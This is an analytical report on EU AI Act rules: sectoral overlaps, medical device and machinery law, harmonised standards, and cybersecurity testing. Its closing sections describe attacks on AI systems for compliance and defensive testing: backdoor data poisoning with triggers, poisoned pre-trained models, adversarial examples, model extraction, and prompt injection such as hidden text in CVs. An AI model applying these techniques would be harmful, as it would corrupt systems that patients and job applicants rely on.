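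The 2026 amendment added a stronger tool, Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit the duties themselves. This power covers Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the technical requirements, and Articles 17 to 25, which include quality management and record-keeping. The Commission may limit a duty only if a Section A law gives equivalent or higher protection and overall protection does not fall. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the sectoral law does not automatically displace the AI Act. A manufacturer gets no relief until the Commission specifies the systems, duties and conditions in a delegated act, a detailed rule that it adopts under powers in the main law.

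The wording allows partial relief. Medical device law already requires a quality management system that covers design, risk and monitoring after sale, so the Commission could probably limit much of Article 17 for the X-ray provider. It would have to keep the part on data management, because device law has no real equivalent. Article 10, on training data and bias, would be much harder to limit for the same reason. The Commission has no power to limit Article 26, so the hospital's duties would stay.

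The Commission must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027, the day after the guidelines are due. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object and can extend this period by another three. In the worst case, the X-ray provider will not learn which duties it can drop until February 2028, six months before the rules apply. A cautious company will have built the full set of controls by then, so the relief will save it little.

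### Why machinery moved to Section B

Machinery law dealt with AI before the AI Act existed. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, covers products from factory robots to robotic lawnmowers. Manufacturers of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning must involve a notified body, even if they follow harmonised standards. Such a component might be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes too close. The same requirement applies if the learning system is built into the robot instead of being sold separately.

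The regulation also contains requirements for the design of such machines:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise later, as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year.
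- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks that could create a hazard.
- Where appropriate, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

This list resembles the AI Act's requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. It doesn't include anything like the Act's detailed rules on training data, and it is unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving".

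Under the original AI Act, the maker of the robot camera would have had to meet both sets of requirements. In recital 42 of the amendment, the legislators gave three reasons for moving machinery to Section B: the risk of overlaps, the sector's specific nature and the need for simpler rules. Similar overlaps exist for medical devices, which were not moved, so the negotiations probably explain more of the decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Parliament had wanted to move every Section A law to Section B, but the final text moved only machinery.

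The European Union attached stricter conditions to this move than it had set for cars and aircraft. The Commission must amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential health and safety requirements, so that it reflects the following parts of the AI Act:

- the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15;
- quality management (Article 17);
- the keeping of logs (Article 19);
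- monitoring after sale (Article 72);
- the reporting of serious incidents (Article 73).

The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, and the amendment requires the new rules to apply by 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas describes that date as the deadline for adopting the rules, but they must be adopted earlier to apply by then. Parliament and Council have two months to object, extendable by two more, so the Commission would need to adopt them by early April 2028 to leave time for the full objection period. Until machinery standards for AI exist, a manufacturer can rely on the AI Act's standards and still get a presumption of conformity.

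Two gaps could remain even if the transfer happens on time. The list leaves out Article 26, so a factory that uses the robot would not have a deployer's duties. The Commission also has to write the additions as "health and safety requirements", which is an awkward form for rules that also protect fundamental rights. If the camera recognises people with dark skin less reliably, they are more likely to be injured, so a safety requirement can cover the problem. A safety requirement fits less easily when a system monitors a worker's movements for safety but also intrudes on the worker's privacy.

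A late transfer would be more serious because the move to Section B has already taken effect, and the amendment does not restore the AI Act's requirements if the Commission misses the date. The robot camera would then be subject only to the Machinery Regulation as it stands.

### The proposed medical device reform

Medical devices may still follow machinery. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a wider reform of device law that would also amend Annex I of the AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices among the problems behind the reform. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, explains that the proposal would move device law to Section B of the annex, so only a few provisions of the AI Act would apply to medical devices.

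The same question came up in the negotiations on the 2026 amendment. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, reports that the Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B. The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and the deal of 7 May kept devices fully within the AI Act, according to Gleiss Lutz, another law firm. However, the separate reform of device law was still under negotiation, and the industry association MedTech Europe called that reform "the critical vehicle" for the concerns the deal had left unresolved.

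The Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version of that reform that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The Council announced its own negotiating position on 8 December 2026, summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). The Council wants to streamline the rules for devices that use AI, set minimum technical requirements for cybersecurity, and align deadlines for reporting cyber incidents with the Cyber Resilience Act. "Streamline" could mean a move to Section B, which the Council had opposed in May, or something milder. The full Parliament still had to adopt its position before negotiations could begin. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en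 diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026), a Spanish health news report, said the vote was due in December.

If the Commission's version became law, the X-ray software would still count as high-risk, but Articles 9 to 15 would no longer apply to it directly. The notified body would no longer have to check the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, and the hospital would lose its duties under Article 26. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopted detailed rules under device law. Hogan Lovells expects the Commission to update the essential requirements for devices and use common specifications. But *AI in Medicine*, an analysis from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, describes a power to adopt rules in future, which is weaker than the Commission's duty to amend machinery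 law by a set date. The software could be on sale for years before any rule required its provider to examine the training data for bias.

Device certificates now last at most five years. As part of the reform, the Council would end routine recertification for most products but keep a single reassessment after five years for higher-risk devices such as artificial heart valves. The X-ray software would probably not fall into that group, so its provider would face periodic surveillance but no fixed date for a complete new review.

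The Commission also proposed redrawing the risk classes for medical software. This could matter more than the choice of list, because software in the lowest class does not need a notified body and so is not high-risk under Article 6(1). A Commission official quoted by RAPS said that turning the underlying matrix into legal wording was "very complicated" and invited suggestions for changes.

In the meantime, the Commission has to decide by August 2027 which AI Act duties to limit for medical devices under Article 2(13), without knowing whether devices will remain in Section A. The X-ray provider doesn't know either, so it can prepare for August 2028 and find that the duties have been removed, or wait for the reform and risk missing the deadline.

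### Should each sector have its own AI rules?

Manufacturers argue that the risk from an AI system cannot be separated from the risk of the product that contains it. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes software to help pathologists detect cancer. The company must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate pathway for the AI component would duplicate that work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check". Its other example is a glucose monitor, whose errors matter because of their effect on the patient. It therefore wants device specialists to assess the AI within the framework they know, and says that a move to Section B would not reduce oversight.

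The association is right that device assessors know which errors harm patients, and that two sets of standards with different terms for risk would cost money without making anyone safer. A second designation also adds work for notified bodies, which are already scarce. But the AI Act does not create a separate pathway, because the notified body checks the X-ray software against both laws in one assessment. The association also overstates its case when it says the AI requirements add nothing for patients. Looking for groups missing from the training data and testing whether radiologists notice when the software is wrong are both safety checks.

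*Medical AI at Risk*, a campaign paper from Health Action International, opposes the Parliament's plan. The organisation, which campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, objects that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. It also warns of fragmentation and inconsistent standards across sectors. It argues that the resulting uncertainty could delay the use of AI in healthcare, because doctors and patients need to trust a system before they adopt it.

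The warning about lost obligations is accurate for the period before the Commission writes sectoral rules. The main uncertainty is how long that period would last. Stephen Gilbert, who researches medical device regulation and was quoted by Medical Device Network, welcomes the idea of bringing the AI requirements into device law but expects a "disorderly transition" before any benefits arrive. Fragmentation is a longer-term risk. If eleven product laws each had their own version of the data and oversight rules, a company supplying the same image-recognition model for medical devices, toys and lifts might have to prove the same property in three different ways.

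Sectoral rules could protect people as well as common rules do if the Commission had to transfer every relevant requirement by a fixed date and the AI Act applied until then. The machinery arrangement has a fixed date and covers most of the requirements, but it removed the AI Act's protection before they were transferred. The instructions for cars and aircraft set no date. The case for keeping medical devices in Section A is therefore stronger for now. Article 2(13) is a safer way to remove real duplication because the Commission must establish equivalence before it limits a duty.

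### Consumer products outside the high-risk rules

Most AI in consumer goods is not high-risk, but it still has to be safe. Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation (EU) 2023/988 has applied to risks in consumer products that more specific EU laws don't cover. Recital 166 of the AI Act describes it as a safety net for products whose AI is not high-risk.

An exercise mirror might monitor its owner's workouts and recommend heavier weights. The law on radio equipment covers its wireless parts and electrical safety, while the risk that bad advice injures the owner's back probably falls under the General Product Safety Regulation. That regulation requires the manufacturer to analyse the risks and draw up technical documentation before sale. Where relevant, the manufacturer must also consider the product's learning and predictive functions and any cybersecurity features needed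 for safety. The regulation does not require a notified body or provide for a CE marking. Authorities can order a recall if the mirror proves dangerous.

The regulation leaves gaps. It defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software, so it is disputable whether it covers an exercise app without a mirror. It also does not protect people affected by the CV-ranking tool, because the tool is not a consumer product and does not endanger anyone's physical safety.

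Safety law also affects who pays after an accident. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, but must normally prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. From August 2028, a patient whose tumour the X-ray software missed could rely on this presumption by showing that the software breached the AI Act's accuracy requirement. If medical devices moved to Section B, the patient would have to show an equivalent breach of device law instead. The directive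 covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. An applicant whom the CV-ranking tool unfairly ranked last would have to rely on other law, because the directive does not cover a lost job opportunity.

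## Who writes the technical standards, and are they ready?

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, write the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France. Only one standard is finished. It describes how a provider should organise its work, so following it does not show that the X-ray software finds enough tumours.

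### From request to legal effect

A harmonised standard normally goes through six steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that names the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act, it asked for standards on ten subjects.
2. A committee drafts the text. For AI, this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.
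3. The national bodies open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment.
4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national members hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against its request and the Act.
6. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The presumption of conformity begins only at the sixth step, when the European Commission cites the standard. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have published but the Commission has not cited has no legal effect under the Act, though it may be good engineering advice. The Commission explains in its public questions and answers that citation shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, so an authority that doubts a system must show that the system breaks the rules.

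The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. Each harmonised standard has an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. If the X-ray provider followed a cited cybersecurity standard, authorities would presume that the software met the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the provider would still have to prove the software's accuracy. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, and withdrawal ends the presumption.

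The European Commission's check is fairly demanding on paper. Its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman lists some of the criteria: the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. When about a dozen officials applied these criteria to all the AI drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the drafts and how they fitted together. The Commission later said it would also check each requested standard before the public enquiry, to find serious faults while the committee can still correct them.

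### Where each standard stands

Most of the stages below come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official standards website. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Number | AI Act article | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
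| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Draft text available, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy of image analysis | prEN 18281 | 15 | In development |
| Robustness | None listed | 15 | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft text available, July 2026 |
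| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development |

Slovenian editions of the logging and cybersecurity drafts are dated 1 July 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and a second catalogue entry from the online shop iTeh Standards. National bodies usually issue a draft in this form for the public enquiry, so these two drafts are probably ahead of the others.

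No draft on the July list has robustness in its title, but the list names only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, so a robustness draft may be among the rest. In December 2025, prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness and was due to go to public enquiry in February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin on the committee's work from the European Trade Union Confederation. At that time, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split those subjects into three parts, and transparency has taken the number 18229-2. An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks, but it was not written to match the Act, and the Commission has not cited it.

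The history of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the other standards will take. Its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026 and its formal vote on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and the Commission cited it on 14 October. The citation came almost nine months after the enquiry closed, and an enquiry itself can take twelve weeks. At the same pace, a draft would have to go to enquiry by about the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite it before 2 December 2027, when the rules for the CV-ranking tool begin to apply. The cybersecurity and logging standards could be ready in time. The drafts on risk management, bias and datasets will be late unless the committee has already sent them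 to enquiry or works faster than it did on EN 18286.

### Why a management standard is not enough

EN 18286 sets quality management system requirements for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. For the provider of the CV-ranking tool, it changes only one of the three checks in internal control, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything".

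The quality management standard might not give providers the presumption of conformity under Article 40. In its 2025 request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described that presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can cover Article 17, since it requested one and then cited it, but a court might read Article 40 more narrowly.

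Many companies already hold a certificate for another management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which an international committee published in 2023. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation manages AI in line with its own objectives and considers risks that include those to itself, such as lost business or a damaged reputation, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment firm with an orderly management system could review its risks every quarter and still sell a tool that ranks women lower, seeing no problem because its customers have not complained.

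A product requirement would apply to the tool itself. It might state which groups the provider must compare, on what data and by which measure, so that two examiners testing the same tool would get the same result. A management standard such as EN 18286 cannot replace this, because a company can follow good procedures and still build a poor system. EN 18286 is still stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 because it ties the company's procedures to the Act.

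EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 may become harder to tell apart. In November 2025, CEN and CENELEC opened an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. If they adopt it, its number will also begin with "EN", but it will not give a presumption of conformity unless the Commission reverses its view and cites it.

### Missed deadlines and the fast track

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with an April 2025 deadline that the standards bodies missed. It replaced the request in 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2026, according to slides by the JTC 21 secretariat in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament's timeline instead lists the extended deadline as August 2025. Only EN 18286 met the August 2026 deadline.

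The secretariat said the work was late because the subject was new, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true, because a committee can attract hundreds of people and still have few who know how to write a testable requirement for a neural network. In December 2025, the group working on datasets was asking for more contributions, while the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft after the Commission found that it did not yet meet the conditions for citation.

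In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then show them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote.

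According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), several committee members objected, warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken the principle of consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. The fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which had been among the hardest subjects to agree on.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. Their rules already allowed them to skip the formal vote. The stronger objection is that, without that vote, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If an equality body pointed out that the bias standard overlooked older applicants, for example, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the text uncorrected.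 If the Commission then cited it, providers would get a presumption of conformity from a standard with a known gap. The Commission's review would be the main safeguard against this.

EN 18286 did have a formal vote, so the shortcut has yet to prove itself.

### Who sits on the committee?

The dispute over the fast track is part of a larger one about whether private committees should write rules with legal effect. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

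About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. They included representatives of consumers, trade unions and small businesses, as well as Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The Commission also cites a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

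That figure does not settle the argument. It comes from a questionnaire, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. A headcount also does not show who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting. "Independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and the public cannot check, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and high costs still make it hard for consumer groups and trade unions to take part. It gives the consumer association about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for all their standards work, of which AI is only one part.

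The Commission defends a central role for industry because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude anyone whose company provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to bar industry experts, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret, since publishing a list of affiliations would exclude nobody.

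The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). But two days later, the Ombudsman announced a request to the Commission for more openness in the work of the standards bodies (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

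### Standards behind a paywall

CEN and CENELEC fund themselves partly by selling standards through their national members. A company normally has to buy EN 18286 to read it, and so does a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the provider of the CV-ranking tool had to do.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development closely. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because people should be able to read the law that affects them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards it has cited, which since October 2026 should include EN 18286.

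The Commission argues that draft standards have no legal effect, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to them, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC cite the public enquiry as evidence of openness, along with a website and newsletter that go beyond their usual practice. But the enquiry comes after the committee has made most of its choices, and under the fast track a comment might change only the next edition.

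### Should engineers settle questions of rights?

The bias standard shows why it matters who sits on the committee. Suppose the CV-ranking tool shortlists 20% of men and 10% of women. The provider might reply that the tool treats men and women with the same length of experience alike, and that fewer of the women have the ten years the job requires. An engineer can measure the gap accurately and check the provider's explanation. But whether it is fair to require ten years' experience, and how large a gap is acceptable, are questions of discrimination law and politics.

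According to the trade union newsletter, the forms of bias the draft covers include bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Job applicants do not write that specification, so if the final text let the provider and the employer decide which bias is unwanted, a provider could meet the standard without addressing the bias that matters most to applicants.

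In the Commission's view, the safeguards are its own review of whether a standard guarantees the level of protection that the Act requires, and the right of the Parliament and member states to object after citation. The Commission also says that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law. A limit on how unequal shortlists can be would look technical but would partly be a political choice. The review criteria also make it hard to decide whether to include one, because drafters must avoid interpreting the law but also leave no room for arbitrary choices. Drafters would be interpreting the law if they set a numerical limit, but without one each provider could choose its own.

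The standard could sensibly specify what to measure, on which data and how to report it, while legislators and courts decide how large a gap is acceptable. Providers would lose some of the certainty they want from a standard, but authorities would at least have comparable figures for every CV-ranking tool.

### Common specifications as the fallback

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. It can do so only if it has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. A provider who departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same subject, it repeals the overlapping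 specifications.

Common specifications would answer part of the complaint about legitimacy, since a public institution would write them and anyone could read them for free. However, the Commission would need the same scarce experts as the committee. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Meanwhile, it might fill gaps with guidance. That would help the provider of the CV-ranking tool decide what to test, but guidance gives no presumption of conformity and would not let the provider of a biometric system avoid a notified body.

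## What must a cybersecurity assessment of an AI system test?

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider's technical solutions must, where appropriate, address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the law does not require a system to withstand every attack.

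The same article's requirements on accuracy and robustness cover failures that involve no attacker, such as missed tumours on images from an old machine. The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity is blurred. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret both as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and they find shortcomings in the provisions on each.

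### What ordinary security testing misses

An ordinary security tester looks for faults in code and configuration, such as a missing password check or an outdated software library. A developer can usually locate these faults and patch them. The CV-ranking tool could pass every such test and still put the wrong applicant first, because its behaviour depends on patterns that a model learned from data. An attacker may not need to break in, since an applicant can hide text in a CV and submit it through the normal upload form. Afterwards there may be no line of code to repair, so the provider retrains the model or adds a filter, and then has to measure whether the attack works less often.

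Ordinary security testing is still necessary, because someone who steals an administrator's password can replace the X-ray model without knowing anything about machine learning. The Cyber Resilience Act covers much of this ordinary security for products within its scope.

### The attacks an assessor has to try

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the data from which a model learns. One common form plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input and then does what the attacker wants. The attacker needs a way to add or relabel training examples, perhaps through a data supplier, a labelling contractor or a public website that the provider copies. An assessor can check where the data came from and who could change them, and can run a trial attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows a typical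 design. The researchers trained image classifiers on clean data, then retrained them at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Each poisoned image carried a small white square and a false label. They then tested the models on clean images and on images with the square. A poisoned model can score well on clean images, so an assessor could easily miss the backdoor without the second test.

Model poisoning targets a pre-trained component that the provider builds on, such as an image-recognition network from a public library. The attacker needs influence over the component's developer or the download. An assessor can verify a digital signature, but this proves only that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it. The component also needs to be tested for backdoors before and after the provider's own training, because training on clean data may not remove them. In *Poisoning Attacks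 on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept training a poisoned language model on clean text. The backdoor weakened only slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has altered slightly so that the model makes a mistake. On an X-ray, the alteration can be a faint pattern that a radiologist would not notice. The attacker needs access to the image before the software reads it, and some knowledge of the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

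- full access to the model's parameters and internal states;
- the ability to submit inputs and see the model's confidence scores;
- the ability to submit inputs and see only the final answer.

To test the X-ray software, an assessor limits how much an image may change, searches within that limit for a change that makes the software miss a tumour it had flagged, and reports how often the search succeeds. The most thorough search uses the model's parameters. Under Annex VII, a notified body gets access to the parameters only as a last resort, so it will often have to rely on the provider's results for this test.

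Confidentiality attacks extract information from a system, usually by querying it many times. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs features of the training data from the system's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and works out whether it was in the training set, which could reveal that the person was a patient at a particular cancer clinic. In model extraction, the attacker collects enough answers to train a copy of the system. To test for membership inference, an assessor can run the attack on records from inside and outside the training set and check whether it tells them apart better than chance. To test for extraction, the assessor limits the attack to a fixed number of queries and measures how closely the copy's answers match the original's.

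*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as covering interference with a system's behaviour rather than theft of the model. That fits the opening sentence of Article 15(5), but the paragraph later lists confidentiality attacks, so a provider can't leave them out. Theft can also make interference easier. Someone who has extracted a copy of the X-ray model can search for adversarial examples on it without the provider noticing thousands of odd queries.

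The article does not define model flaws. The term probably covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without corrupting the training data or disguising an input. For instance, a CV-ranking tool might give a higher score to anyone who pastes the whole job advertisement into their CV. No standard attack will reveal every such flaw, so the assessor needs people who know how recruiters and applicants behave.

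The article's list omits prompt injection, the most obvious threat to systems that use language models. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282, defines two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters crafted instructions into the system themselves, for example in a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in a document, web page or other data that the system will process later. Both are attempts to alter a system's outputs, and the article's phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" is broad enough to cover them. Even if it were not, Article 9 would require the provider to address prompt injection as a foreseeable risk.

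### From circumstances to acceptance criteria

prEN 18282 is meant to turn Article 15(5) into requirements that a provider can follow and an assessor can check. The German enquiry on it closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the national standards body's catalogue entry, which prices the draft at €149.80 or more. The free preview contains the introduction, the table of contents and part of the definitions. The public can therefore follow the requirements themselves, in clauses 5 to 12, only through their headings, which suggest this sequence:

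1. The provider describes the circumstances in which the system operates and the assets that an attacker might target. A binding annex covers AI-specific assets.
2. It identifies vulnerabilities specific to AI.
3. It identifies the threats that could exploit them, and links each threat to vulnerabilities and measures.
4. It decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept, and connects them to the system's general risk management.
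5. It selects measures against each of the five problems named in Article 15(5). For each one, the draft has separate headings for measures that prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.
6. It tests the system for resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model. It also combines attacks and uses red teams, which are groups of people who play the attacker.
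7. It documents all of this, including what the deployer needs to know.

The first step affects all the later ones, because the same image-recognition model faces different attackers in a locked hospital network than in a service that anyone can use online. The draft defines risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its probability. A note to that definition refers to harm "to an organization", which doesn't fit the AI Act well. The Commission rejected the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. A provider that took the note literally could rate hidden text in CVs as a minor risk, because the people who lose out are the honest applicants. The draft's introduction does mention harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the final version should use that wording in the note too.

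The table shows what the five kinds of measure could mean for poisoned training images and for hidden text in a CV.

| Measure | X-ray software | CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Limit who can add or relabel images, and record every change | Rank only the text that a human reader can see |
| Detect | Search the images and the trained model for signs of a trigger | Compare the visible text with the text the software extracts |
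| Respond | Suspend the affected version | Send the CV to a recruiter before ranking it |
| Resolve | Remove the poisoned images and retrain | Extract the text again and repeat the ranking |
| Control | Have radiologists read every image themselves | Keep the tool from rejecting anyone automatically |

The draft gives generative AI less space. The threats specific to it share one heading, while data poisoning has five. That section runs for about a page, from page 35 to the start of the clause on testing on page 36. Prompt injection may also come up elsewhere in the draft, but a provider of a CV tool that runs on a language model probably won't find much detail in this section.

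The clause on testing has a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, which is encouraging because a test result means little without them. CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution is adequate, but the section on acceptance criteria begins on the same page as the section on red teams and the clause on documentation. A section that short can hardly set a pass mark for every attack on every kind of system, so the provider will probably have to set its own criteria and justify them.

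Two provisions limit what compliance with the standard would prove. The standard does not cover conventional security, so a provider could comply fully and still leave its image archive open to anyone who guesses a password. It also lets a provider use another measure where a particular technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable because no dependable technique exists for some attacks. A notified body will read the justification for the X-ray software, but nobody outside the company has to read the one for the CV-ranking tool before it is sold.

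ETSI, the standards organisation for telecommunications, has already published a separate European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). It may help with good practice, but the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act.

### Poisoned X-ray images

Suppose the X-ray provider buys images from several hospitals and pays a contractor to label them. Someone at the contractor adds a faint mark to a few hundred images that show tumours and labels them as healthy. The trained software finds tumours as well as it would have without the tampering, except in images with the mark. The provider's accuracy tests don't detect the problem because none of the test images has the mark.

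An attacker might not need many poisoned images. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review of laboratory studies, reports attack success rates of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images in training sets of 10,000 to a million. Much of that work used general photo collections instead of medical images, so the figures are only a rough guide for X-rays.

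Souly and colleagues provide firmer evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs, though for language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training data. When the researchers planted a backdoor in a finished chat model through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

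An assessor who tests only poisoning rates of 5% or more, as in the white-square experiment, is testing an attack that a provider has a fair chance of noticing. A harder test would put a few hundred poisoned images in a full-sized training set. It is still an open question whether poisoning an image model also takes a near-constant number of samples.

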